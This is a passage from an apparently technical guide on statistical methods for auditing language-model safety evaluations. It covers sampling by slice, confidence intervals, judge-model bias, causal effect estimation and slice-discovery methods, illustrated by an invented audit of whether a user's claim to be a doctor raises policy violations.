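Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, would reduce the noise, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior being tested. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word. If it answers only yes or no, and the unsafe answer has a 42% chance, the unsafe answer will never appear and the 40-point effect will disappear from the results. For one-word answers, the auditor can sometimes read the probabilities directly from the model, which eliminates the sampling noise without changing the behavior.

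Using the same prompts in both conditions also cancels out differences in difficulty between prompts. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance by a third. The reduction is small if violations are rare on every prompt when the claim is absent, as in the low-resource slice, because there is little variation to cancel.

The auditor should also check the procedure on a comparison with no true effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. In the invented audit, the auditor would run every prompt twice without the claim and compare the two runs. If the analysis keeps finding an effect between them, it is flawed.

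### Sampling by slice

Bi and colleagues point out that random evaluation rarely detects harms in small subgroups, so they recommend directing queries toward rare cases. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 pairs in the invented audit. The last four columns give standard errors in percentage points.

| Design | Pairs (ordinary / English medical / low-resource medical) | Ordinary | English medical | Low-resource medical | Average effect |
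|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,900 / 80 / 20 | 0.045 | 2.9 | 11.5 | 0.058 |
| Most precise average | 9,348 / 435 / 217 | 0.046 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.047 |
| Equal numbers | 3,334 / 3,333 / 3,333 | 0.077 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.077 |

The most precise estimate of the average comes from making the number of pairs in each slice proportional to

$$\text{slice share} \times \text{standard deviation of the paired difference}.$$

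Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The standard deviation is about 0.04 for ordinary prompts, 0.26 for English medical prompts and 0.51 for prompts in the low-resource language. The low-resource slice therefore gets almost 11 times as many pairs as it would in a random sample. Even an auditor who cares only about the average should oversample the rare slices.

With equal numbers of pairs in each slice, the auditor can measure both medical effects to within about a point, but the average is somewhat less precise. To calculate that average, the auditor has to weight each slice's effect by its slice share. Averaging all the pairs without weighting would give +11.7 points instead of +0.04.

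The auditor needs far fewer pairs if the aim is only to detect effects above a certain size. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect requires about 210 pairs in the English medical slice and 825 in the low-resource slice, by the same power calculation as for the average effect. The total is about a tenth of the original sample.

In practice, an auditor has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot. In a pilot of 20 pairs of English medical prompts, there is a 24% chance that the two answers agree in every pair. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and Neyman allocation would assign no more prompts to the slice. To prevent this, the auditor can set a minimum number of pairs for every slice.

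Finding enough prompts can also be difficult. The auditor would have to search about 410,000 messages to collect 825 from a slice that makes up 0.2% of them. Many testers instead write or translate a few questions and produce several variants of each, but the variants are not independent.

### Intervals for small and clustered samples

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations has a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In a small slice where violations are rare, both this approximation and the estimated standard error can be poor.

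In the pilot with 20 English medical pairs, there is a 24% chance that every pair agrees. The estimated effect and its standard error are then both zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true effect of −5 points. The interval therefore misses the true effect at least 24% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder version of the problem even with 100 questions, where nominal 95% intervals for a single model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about plausible scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared Bowyer et al.'s method for paired yes-or-no scores with one by Bonett and Price, and found that the Bonett–Price interval did better in the worst cases and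 was faster to compute. Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For paired yes-or-no scores, none of the bootstrap methods reached the stated coverage even with 100 pairs.

The Bonett–Price interval is easy to calculate by hand. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the answer with the claim is a violation, and $c$ the number in which only the answer without it is. Then add one imaginary pair of each kind:

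$$p_b = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \qquad p_c = \frac{c+1}{n+2}, \qquad (p_b - p_c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_b + p_c - (p_b - p_c)^2}{n+2}}.$$

When all 20 pairs agree, the interval runs from −13 to +13 points instead of from 0 to 0. If there are eight violations with the claim and none without it, the interval runs from +13 to +60 points, so 20 pairs are enough to show that the claim does harm. An auditor who computes intervals for hundreds of slices also needs to correct for the number of slices searched, which the next section covers.

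Using similar prompts can also make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on 100 school problems at a time. When each problem came from a different template, the score's standard deviation across samples was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The intervals were about as wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

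The standard way to allow for this is the design effect. If each source supplies $m$ prompts, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar results from the same source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated a $\rho$ of 0.74 for the math templates. Suppose the auditor's 200 low-resource medical prompts were ten paraphrases each of 20 questions, and the claim's effects were equally similar within a question. The standard error would rise from 3.6 points to 10, and the 200 prompts would be worth about 26 independent ones. For tasks from the same software repository, by contrast, Qiu found a typical $\rho$ of only about 0.04, and the standard error would rise to just 4.2 points.

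With many sources, the auditor can estimate the uncertainty from the data by treating each source as a unit, for example with Miller's formula for clustered standard errors. This also fails when there are few sources. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. In a test on coding tasks from a single repository, the intervals never contained it. Widening the ordinary intervals with a value of $\rho$ from earlier data worked better, and those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. This method did not work for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so an auditor who counts a prompt as unsafe if any of several answers is unsafe shouldn't rely on it.

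### Borrowing strength across slices

Even with the right intervals, estimates from 20 pairs are noisy. A hierarchical model reduces the noise by assuming that the slices' true effects come from a common distribution. It pulls each estimate toward the overall mean, and pulls hardest on the noisiest ones. In the simplest version, which *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) sets out,

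$$\text{shrunken estimate} = w \times \text{slice estimate} + (1-w) \times \text{overall mean}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_n^2},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the true effects between slices and $\sigma_n^2$ is the squared standard error of the slice's estimate. If every slice has the same standard error, this reduces the mean squared error across slices.

Clinical researchers use such models to compare effects across a trial's subgroups, which typically number 10 to 30 according to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026). For AI evaluations, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute provide a framework called *HiBayES*.

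Shrinkage works badly when one slice is very different from the rest. Suppose the auditor tests 40 equally weighted slices with 20 pairs each, and the violation rate without the claim is 2% in all of them. The claim adds 40 points in one slice and does nothing in the other 39. The mean effect is 1 point and the variance between slices is 39 squared points. (To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the auditor knows both.)

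In the 39 unaffected slices, the standard error is 4.4 points and $w$ is 0.67. If chance produces two extra violations with the claim in one of them, the raw estimate is +10 points and the shrunken one is +7. The typical error across these slices falls from 4.4 points to 3.0. But in the affected slice, where the answers vary more, the standard error is 11.5 points and $w$ is only 0.23. An estimate of +40 shrinks to

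$$0.23 \times 40 + 0.77 \times 1 \approx 10 \text{ points}.$$

So shrinkage improves 39 of the 40 estimates but makes the most important one, for the slice with the extreme effect, much worse. Because that slice is also the noisiest, shrinkage increases the mean squared error across all 40 slices by about 40%.

More data weakens the pull. With 200 pairs, the estimate in the affected slice would shrink to about 30 points, and with 2,000 pairs to about 39. The auditor can also change the model. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes one variant that borrows less when subgroups differ widely, and another that groups similar subgroups into clusters and borrows only within each cluster. For example, an auditor might borrow information across the low-resource languages but not from English. Whichever model the auditor chooses, the raw estimates and their intervals are a safer basis for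 deciding which slices to retest.

### Judges that are weaker in some languages

All of these calculations assume that the scores are correct. If a judge model catches a fraction $s$ of violations and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of safe answers, both with and without the claim, then

$$\text{measured effect} = (s - f) \times \text{true effect}.$$

A judge with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$ in English would measure 94% of the effect there. If the same judge had $s = 0.35$ and $f = 0.10$ in the low-resource language, it would measure only 25% of the effect, so the 40-point effect would look like 10 points.

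The errors do more damage when they depend on the feature. Suppose the judge reads the low-resource language poorly and relies on an answer's tone. When the user claims to be a doctor, the model writes in a clinical style, and the judge mistakes this for caution. It catches 90% of violations without the claim but only 10% with it, and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in both cases. The measured rates are then

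$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 98\% = 2.8\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 42\% + 0.01 \times 58\% = 4.8\%,$$

so an effect of 40 points appears as 2.

A judge can also create a false effect. Suppose that, with and without the claim, the true violation rate is 2% and the judge catches 90% of violations. The judge also flags 15% of the safe answers to users who claim to be doctors, because those answers contain drug names, but only 1% of other safe answers. The claim then raises the measured rate from 2.8% to 16.5%. A better judge would find no effect in English, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that the claim is dangerous only in the low-resource language.

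The judge's errors differed by language in the joint testing exercise, and other studies have also found differences between languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that three judge models agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but notably less in Igbo. Overall accuracy can also hide a difference between languages. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a small judge model that was slightly more accurate in Hindi (83.5%) than in English (81.5%), but scored 0.250 in Hindi and 0.075 in English on a measure of how easily longer answers sway it. That test used only ten reference answers per language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found that researchers often fail to check judges adequately against humans in low-resource languages.

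High agreement with humans does not rule out a false effect. Arawjo had six judge models score 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. The judges' agreement with trained human raters looked good enough for most researchers, with a kappa of 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the judges' average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human raters' did not (p = 0.47).

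Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every answer, and people score a random sample. In its simplest form, the corrected effect is

$$\text{judge's effect on all prompts} + \text{mean of (human effect} - \text{judge's effect) on the human-scored prompts}.$$

In the example where the judge's scores show only 2 points, the human scores would add about 38 points. The auditor doesn't need to know why the judge is wrong, but people have to score both answers to each sampled prompt. Because the judge's errors can differ by language, every slice needs its own human scores. Arawjo suggests at least 30 per condition.

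How much the judge then contributes depends on its quality. With $N_{\text{lab}}$ human-scored items out of $N$, and a squared correlation $\rho^2$ between the judge's scores and the human ones, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

human scores alone. With 30 human-scored items out of 300, a good judge ($\rho^2 = 0.6$) makes them worth 65, while a poor one ($\rho^2 = 0.2$) makes them worth only 37. In a language where the judge is weak, the precision of the result therefore depends mainly on how many answers native speakers can read.

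The choice of judge adds uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring variation between judge models and between their instructions made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Scoring more answers with the same judge doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the judge's bias stays the same.

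### Using logged conversations

Logs of real conversations contain prompts that no tester would think to write. In these logs, some users claim a profession and many don't. The difference between the two groups' violation rates equals the effect of the claim only under two conditions.

*Unconfoundedness* means that, among conversations with the same recorded characteristics, whether the user makes the claim is unrelated to how the model would have answered with or without it. This assumption fails if self-described doctors ask riskier questions and the log doesn't record the risk. Suppose the claim has no effect, and the model breaks its policy on 30% of risky questions and 2% of others. If 60% of self-described doctors' questions are risky, compared with 10% of everyone else's, the violation rates will be 18.8% and 4.8%, so the claim will appear to add 14 percentage points.

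*Overlap* means that every kind of prompt has some chance of appearing with the claim and some chance of appearing without it. The log also has to contain enough examples of both, and small slices are the most likely to have too few. Suppose 2% of messages in every slice include the claim. A log of 10,000 messages has about 200 with the claim, nearly all of them ordinary. The chance that the log has no examples with the claim is 20% for English medical prompts and 67% for low-resource medical prompts. Recording more characteristics, such as the riskiness of the question, makes unconfoundedness more plausible but divides each slice into smaller groups.

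If the outcome is the model's own behavior, the auditor can avoid both problems by taking prompts from the log and running each one with and without the claim. That doesn't work when the outcome is a user's reaction, because the user saw only one answer. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes using the randomness in how the system produced that answer. Suppose a developer wants to know whether friendly answers keep people talking. For each conversation, the developer records the answer the user saw, another answer the model could have given, and the relative probability of the two. When only one of the two is friendly, the user saw that one or the other by chance, so the developer can estimate the effect without knowing everything about the user.

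The result is the effect of friendly answers as the system writes them. If friendly answers tend to be longer, the result includes the effect of the extra length. This is useful to a developer deciding whether to make the product friendlier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of friendliness.

### Learning how the effect varies

The auditor can train a model to estimate the effect for each prompt from characteristics such as language, topic and length, instead of measuring the effect one slice at a time. The training data are these characteristics, whether the claim was present, and whether the answer was a violation.

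*Meta-learners* build this estimate from ordinary prediction models. An S-learner trains a single model to predict violations, with the claim as one of its inputs, and compares the model's predictions with and without the claim. When the claim matters in only 0.2% of prompts, the model can predict almost perfectly without using it, and the estimated effect will then be zero everywhere. A T-learner avoids this problem by training one model on answers with the claim and another on answers without it, then subtracting one prediction from the other. But in a slice with 20 prompts both predictions are noisy, and the difference between their errors can look like an effect.

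The R-learner, which Feldman and colleagues use, first predicts two things from the prompt's characteristics $X$: the outcome, $\hat\mu(X)$, and the probability that the claim is present, $\hat\pi(X)$. Each prediction comes from models trained on other parts of the data, so that no prompt influences its own prediction. The method then looks for the effect function $h$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\big) - h(X_i)\big(T_i - \hat\pi(X_i)\big)\Big]^2,$$

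where $Y_i$ is the outcome and $T_i$ is 1 if the claim is present and 0 if not. Where overlap is poor, $T_i - \hat\pi(X_i)$ is close to zero, and the data say almost nothing about $h$.

Paired runs simplify the problem. Every prompt appears once with the claim and once without, so $\hat\pi$ is exactly one half, and minimizing the formula amounts to fitting $h$ to the difference between the two answers. The auditor can therefore skip the meta-learners and train one model on the paired differences, although there will still be few examples from rare slices.

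A *causal forest*, a method developed by Stefan Wager and Susan Athey, searches for groups of prompts in which a feature has different effects. It builds many decision trees, each of which uses a random part of the data and divides the prompts by their characteristics where the effects differ most. Measuring the effects on the same data used to choose these boundaries would exaggerate them, because a boundary may have been chosen for a difference that arose by chance. In *honest splitting*, each tree therefore uses half of its data to choose the boundaries and the other half to measure the effect in each group. The forest averages the trees to estimate the effect for any prompt, with a confidence interval.

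Honest splitting leaves few prompts from a rare slice for either choosing boundaries or measuring effects. A random sample of 10,000 prompts contains about 20 from the low-resource medical slice. If each tree uses half of the sample, it has about ten of them, five for choosing boundaries and five for measuring. If the group that contains those last five also includes 20 unaffected prompts, the measured effect falls from 40 points to 8. With 3,333 prompts from the slice, as in the equal design, each tree would have over 800 for each task.

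An auditor can check any such model with *sorted group effects*, a method by Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors. The auditor trains the model on half of the prompts and uses it to rank the other half by predicted effect. They then divide the ranked prompts into groups, often fifths, and measure the actual effect in each. If the model has learned nothing, the groups will show similar effects. The auditor repeats this with many random splits of the data and combines the results, so that they don't depend on one lucky split.

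Fifths are much too large for a rare slice. Even if the model ranked every low-resource medical prompt at the top, these prompts would make up only 1% of the top fifth, and the effect in that group would be 0.4 points. With 5,000 prompts to rank, the standard error would be about 0.25 points, so the auditor could not distinguish the effect from chance. In the top 0.2%, the effect would be the full 40 points, but that group would contain only ten prompts, and an imperfect ranking would replace some of them with unaffected prompts.

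## Searching for slices nobody named in advance

All the methods so far need the auditor to record the right characteristics. If the profession claim were dangerous only when a prompt mentioned a child's weight, a table of results by language and topic would dilute the effect, and so would a causal forest given only those two characteristics. *Slice discovery* instead searches the prompts themselves for groups with unusual results, which people can then try to describe.

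### Defining the problem

Researchers built most of these methods for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, such as X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the standard definition. Each input $x$ has a correct label $y$ and may belong to hidden slices, with $S^{(j)} = 1$ for members of slice $j$ and 0 for everything else. The model underperforms on slice $j$ if

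$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy} \mid S^{(j)} = 1] < \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy} \mid S^{(j)} = 0] - \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap that matters. The method receives the model and some labeled examples, but not the slice memberships. It has to return functions $\psi$ that each mark some examples as a group, and it succeeds if every true slice $u$ has a function $v$ that selects mostly its members:

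$$P(S^{(u)} = 1 \mid \psi^{(v)} = 1) > \beta.$$

A function can pass this test even if it picks out ten members of a slice and misses a thousand others. Ten examples may be enough to guess what the slice is, but not to measure an effect in it.

The groups also have to be *coherent*, meaning that people can understand what their members share. Without this requirement the problem is trivial, because a search could return the set of all errors, which has a 100% error rate. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models that learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly by the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. These models often failed on patients without a drain. A doctor would understand that slice at once, but the hospital's data may not record who had a drain.

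### Grouping failures by content

Domino works in three steps. It first converts each image into an embedding, using a model trained on images and captions together, so that an image lies near text that describes it. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of clusters, by maximizing

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S^{(j)})\, P(z_i \mid S^{(j)})\, P(y_i \mid S^{(j)})^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S^{(j)})^{\gamma},$$

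where $z_i$ is the embedding, $y_i$ the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction. If $\gamma$ is zero, the clusters depend only on content. A larger $\gamma$ favors clusters whose members fail in the same way. Finally, Domino averages the embeddings in each cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and looks through thousands of phrases for the closest match.

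Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice the model failed on. It found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. No clustering method can find a slice if the embedding doesn't capture what its members share, so the choice of embedding matters. With trained models on natural images, embeddings from outside models gave nearly 15 points higher precision than the classifier's own activations.

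Domino's mixture model assumes that each cluster is a roughly oval cloud in the embedding space. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* drops this assumption. It links each example to its nearest neighbors and looks for a set of examples with high losses and many links among them. If $q_{ij}$ is 1 when $j$ is one of $i$'s nearest neighbors and 0 otherwise, the method chooses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 to maximize

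$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le r n,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$, $\lambda$ sets the importance of coherence, and $r$ is the largest allowed slice share. The examples with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the user removes these examples and runs the search again.

On 886 of Domino's test settings, this method did better than Domino on every type of slice. For slices that were rare in the training data, 61% of its ten top-ranked examples belonged to the true slice, compared with 53% for Domino. The method also worked on text. A model that recognized 61% of toxic online comments recognized only 25% of those in the slice this method found, compared with 56% in the slice Domino found. The comments in this method's slice mostly defended minority groups, and the model had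 apparently learned to treat such sympathy as a sign that a comment was harmless.

The user has to choose $r$ without knowing the slice's real size. In the invented audit, if $r$ were set to 1%, at least four-fifths of the resulting group would come from outside the low-resource medical slice. If the claim had no effect on those other prompts, the effect in the group would be at most 8 points instead of 40.

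Neither method explains why the model fails. A phrase that fits a cluster describes what its images have in common, which may be unrelated to the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts people understand, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

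For each example the model got wrong, CB-SLICE sets each concept to "present" and then "absent" to see how much the predicted class changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts, favoring groups that share both the true and the predicted concepts. To explain a cluster, it changes each concept again and finds which ones most affect whether an example belongs to that cluster.

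In one slice, the model mistook land birds for water birds. CB-SLICE traced the errors to the concept "medium size", which the model wrongly predicted for these birds. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background alone probably doesn't explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, even though most water birds in the training photos were on water. On this dataset, 83% of CB-SLICE's top-ranked examples belonged to the true slices, compared with 62% for Domino applied to the same kind of model.

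An auditor can't apply CB-SLICE directly to a chatbot, because a chatbot has no such layer of named concepts. A separate concept bottleneck model could learn to predict when the chatbot breaks its policy, but the explanations would be about the separate model. The method also needs good concept labels, so someone must already have thought of the relevant concept.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

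In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found large sets of examples from elsewhere on which the model that did best on the original data did not do best. Developers often choose a model on the assumption that it will do best in both places, which is often true on average.

Their largest reversal was on chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on X-rays from four datasets and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital. Models that were more accurate on the original data were generally more accurate at the new hospital, with a correlation of 0.86. They then used a method called OODSelect, which gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make this correlation as low as possible for a chosen number of images. The correlation was −0.60 on 55,000 of the images, about three-quarters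 of the total.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article (Jarvis, 2026), says that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. This is a little too strong, because the correlation shows that better models tended to do worse on these images, not that the ranking reversed exactly.

Both correlations are possible because a large difference in accuracy on the remaining quarter of the images can outweigh a small opposite difference on the rest. For example, a model that is 2 points less accurate than a second model on 77% of the images but 15 points more accurate on the other 23% is 1.9 points more accurate overall.

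An optimizer that can pick any images might produce a negative correlation by exploiting chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore selected the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The reversal was weaker but persisted even when the two sets had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. The selected images weren't simply the hardest ones, since the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong.

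The researchers held out models but not images, so the result doesn't show that the reversal would recur with new patients. To test that, they would need a rule for recognizing which new patients belong to the group. One category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images, a difference far too small to distinguish the group. Automatically generated descriptions were no better, and those for a dataset of sketches included "extreme weather conditions".

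OODSelect also needs many models, up to 4,200 in these experiments. A developer with hundreds of versions of a language model could use it to look for prompts where the versions that score better overall do worse, but an outside auditor with access to one model could not.

### From error slices to effect slices

To search for places where the profession claim matters, the auditor can replace each prompt's error with its paired difference,

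$$d_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0),$$

which is +1 when only the answer with the claim is a violation. In the manifold method, $d_i$ takes the place of the loss $\ell_i$. In Domino, the outcome without the claim can take the place of the correct label, and the outcome with the claim can take the place of the prediction. Each cluster then has two violation rates, and the difference between them is the claim's effect in that cluster.

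Unlike errors, effects can go in either direction, so the auditor should run the manifold search twice, once with $d_i$ to find prompts where the claim does harm and once with $-d_i$ to find those where it helps. A single search on the absolute value $|d_i|$ would not separate effects from randomness. If the model breaks its policy half the time on some prompts regardless of the claim, the two answers will disagree in 50% of pairs. In the low-resource medical slice, where the effect is 40 points, they disagree in only 42% of pairs, so a search on $|d_i|$ would rank the unaffected prompts higher.

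Paired differences are also noisier than a classifier's errors, which usually recur whenever it is given the same image. In the random sample of 10,000 pairs, about 19 prompts would have $d_i = +1$. Eight of these would come from the low-resource medical slice, and another ten would be ordinary prompts on which the model happened to break its policy only in the run with the claim. The search has to separate the eight, which have something in common, from these ten unrelated prompts.

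Rerunning the 19 prompts ten times in each condition makes this much easier and takes only 380 runs. The eight affected prompts would average about four violations each in ten runs with the claim, while the ordinary ones would have almost none. The auditor has to leave the first run out of the new estimate, because its results determined which prompts were chosen.

With some embeddings, the search would miss the slice. Multilingual embedding models often place translations close together, so medical prompts in English and the low-resource language could end up in one cluster, where the claim's effect is only +4 points. The auditor should repeat the search with an embedding that separates languages, or search each language separately.

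Statisticians who study medical treatments have developed methods that return readable rules instead of clusters. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2025) estimates each person's effect with any machine-learning model, then fits a simple decision tree to the estimates and checks how stable the resulting groups are. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) looks for rules such as "(A and B) or C" and reports the best ones at different trade-offs between a group's size and its effect.

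In the invented audit, "medical and low-resource" covers 0.2% of inputs with an effect of 40 points, and "low-resource" covers 1% with an effect of 8. Chiu's method could return both. It would drop "medical", which also covers 1% of inputs but has an effect of 4 points. The two returned rules contain the same 0.08 points of extra violations, but the narrower rule locates them more precisely.

Any errors in the estimated effects also affect the groups these methods find. *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects without Causal Heuristics* (2025) warns that the groups can be highly sensitive to such errors. With paired runs, the auditor can instead fit the rules to the observed differences, which are noisy but unbiased if the scoring is accurate.

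### Slices proposed in words

Language models can also read the results and suggest what the affected prompts or answers have in common. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* to compare a model before and after a change. They sort prompts into clusters, run both versions on every prompt, and show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from each cluster, which it uses to write one sentence about how the answers differ. Another language model then reads that sentence and new answers from the same cluster, without being told which version produced them, and scores how well each answer fits the sentence. The description passes if the scores separate the two versions better than chance.

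To test the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona. They tested 36 personas, four times each. In every run, at least one cluster on an unrelated subject yielded a description that matched the persona, and on average 65% of the clusters did.

An auditor could use the same procedure to compare answers with and without the profession claim. But the personas detectably changed the model's behavior in 99% of clusters, so we can learn little about rare slices from the experiment. If low-resource medical prompts made up a tenth of a cluster, a sample of 20 pairs would include about two of them, and probably only one would show a violation.

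Sparse autoencoders offer another way to generate descriptions. *Position* (2025), which argues for using them to discover unknown concepts, describes a method by Movva and colleagues. A statistical model selects the autoencoder features that best predict an outcome. A language model then names the concept behind each feature by comparing texts where the feature is strong with texts where it is absent.

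If the outcome is the paired difference, the selected concepts suggest effect slices. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the selection step can use any statistical model, so it can also control for characteristics the auditor already knows. For example, an auditor who has already measured effects by language could search for concepts that predict the effect within a language. But the selection model would have to allow for combinations, because neither "medical" nor "low-resource" alone fully describes the slice.

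### What people infer from a cluster

Most methods rely on a person to look at a cluster and decide what it means. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people get this right. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos and produced 60 groups of images: 20 from Domino, 20 from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and 20 random samples of the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on.

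The researchers then collected new photos that fit each description, whether or not the model had succeeded on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 points lower than on photos of the same object in general. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
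| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The study was small and left out descriptions that matched too few photos, so it provides the least evidence about the rarest slices.

A description could match most of the images in a group and still be wrong. Students' descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups were correct 61% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when at least 15 of the group's 20 images matched the description. The three students who saw each group all agreed in only 25% of cases, and in 30% they gave three different descriptions.

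Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods mislead people because they look for errors. If a model misses 10% of stop signs in every kind of weather, a search for similar-looking errors may still return a cluster of snowy photos in which the model missed most of the signs. "Stop signs in snow" accurately describes the cluster, but the model does no worse in snow. In the invented audit, three of the ten ordinary prompts with $d_i = +1$ might happen to be about cooking. If a search grouped those three, the claim would appear to raise the violation rate by 100 points in that cluster, even though its effect on cooking questions is zero.

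### False discoveries and inflated effects

Even with clear descriptions, a search through many slices will by chance turn up some that look affected. If the auditor tests 1,000 slices at the 5% level and the claim has no effect in any of them, about 50 will appear to show one. Overlap between slices doesn't change this expected number, but it tends to make false alarms come in groups, so an auditor might mistake five related slices for five independent pieces of evidence.

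The largest estimate is also too large, because the search selects slices partly on chance variation in their estimates. Suppose all 1,000 slices have 20 pairs and a violation rate of 2% with or without the claim, so the claim has no effect. The largest estimated effect will almost certainly be at least 15 points, and in about one search in three it will be 20 or more. With 200 pairs per slice, it would still be around 4.5 points. An ordinary confidence interval for the slice with the largest estimate does not account for this selection.

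The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 slices, each needs a p-value below 0.00005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues use, is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 5\%,$$

and reports the first $k$ results. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported results to 5% or less, under standard assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

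Both procedures require knowing the number of tests in advance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool that instead uses *alpha-investing*. The search starts with an allowance for false positives, uses some of it on each test, and gains some back whenever it finds a significant slice. The user can therefore keep searching without deciding beforehand when to stop.

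Corrections like these can discard the slice that matters most. In the random sample, the low-resource medical slice has 20 pairs, and about eight of them contain a violation only with the claim. If the claim made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and eight in the same direction would have a p-value of 0.008. This is strong evidence if the slice was chosen in advance, but far too weak after a search of 1,000 slices, which would require at least 16 disagreements, all in the same direction.

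### Confirming a slice with fresh prompts

New data can settle the question without such a severe correction. The procedure has four steps, and their order matters.

The auditor first sets aside half of the prompts and searches only the other half. All answers to a prompt, and all paraphrases of it, have to stay on the same side, or chance patterns in the searched half will reappear in the half set aside. Splitting leaves few examples of a rare slice. Half of the sample of 10,000 contains about ten low-resource medical prompts and four telltale violations. If the auditor can easily get new prompts later, searching the whole sample is better.

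Next, the auditor replaces a label such as "Cluster 17" with a rule, such as "medical questions in Swahili," that others can apply to a prompt without seeing the model's answers. Several colleagues should write rules independently, because people often interpret the same cluster differently. One might attribute the effect to the language, and another to the mention of doses.

The auditor then collects fresh prompts that fit the rule. The half set aside would also contain only about ten, so most of the prompts have to come from logs or new writing. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool for searching existing data. The user enters a criterion, such as "Muslim", and a language model turns it into a yes-or-no question, refines the wording, adds a few labeled examples and applies the question to every text. In the paper's example, this finds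 comments about Saudi Arabia and Turkey that a keyword search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss.

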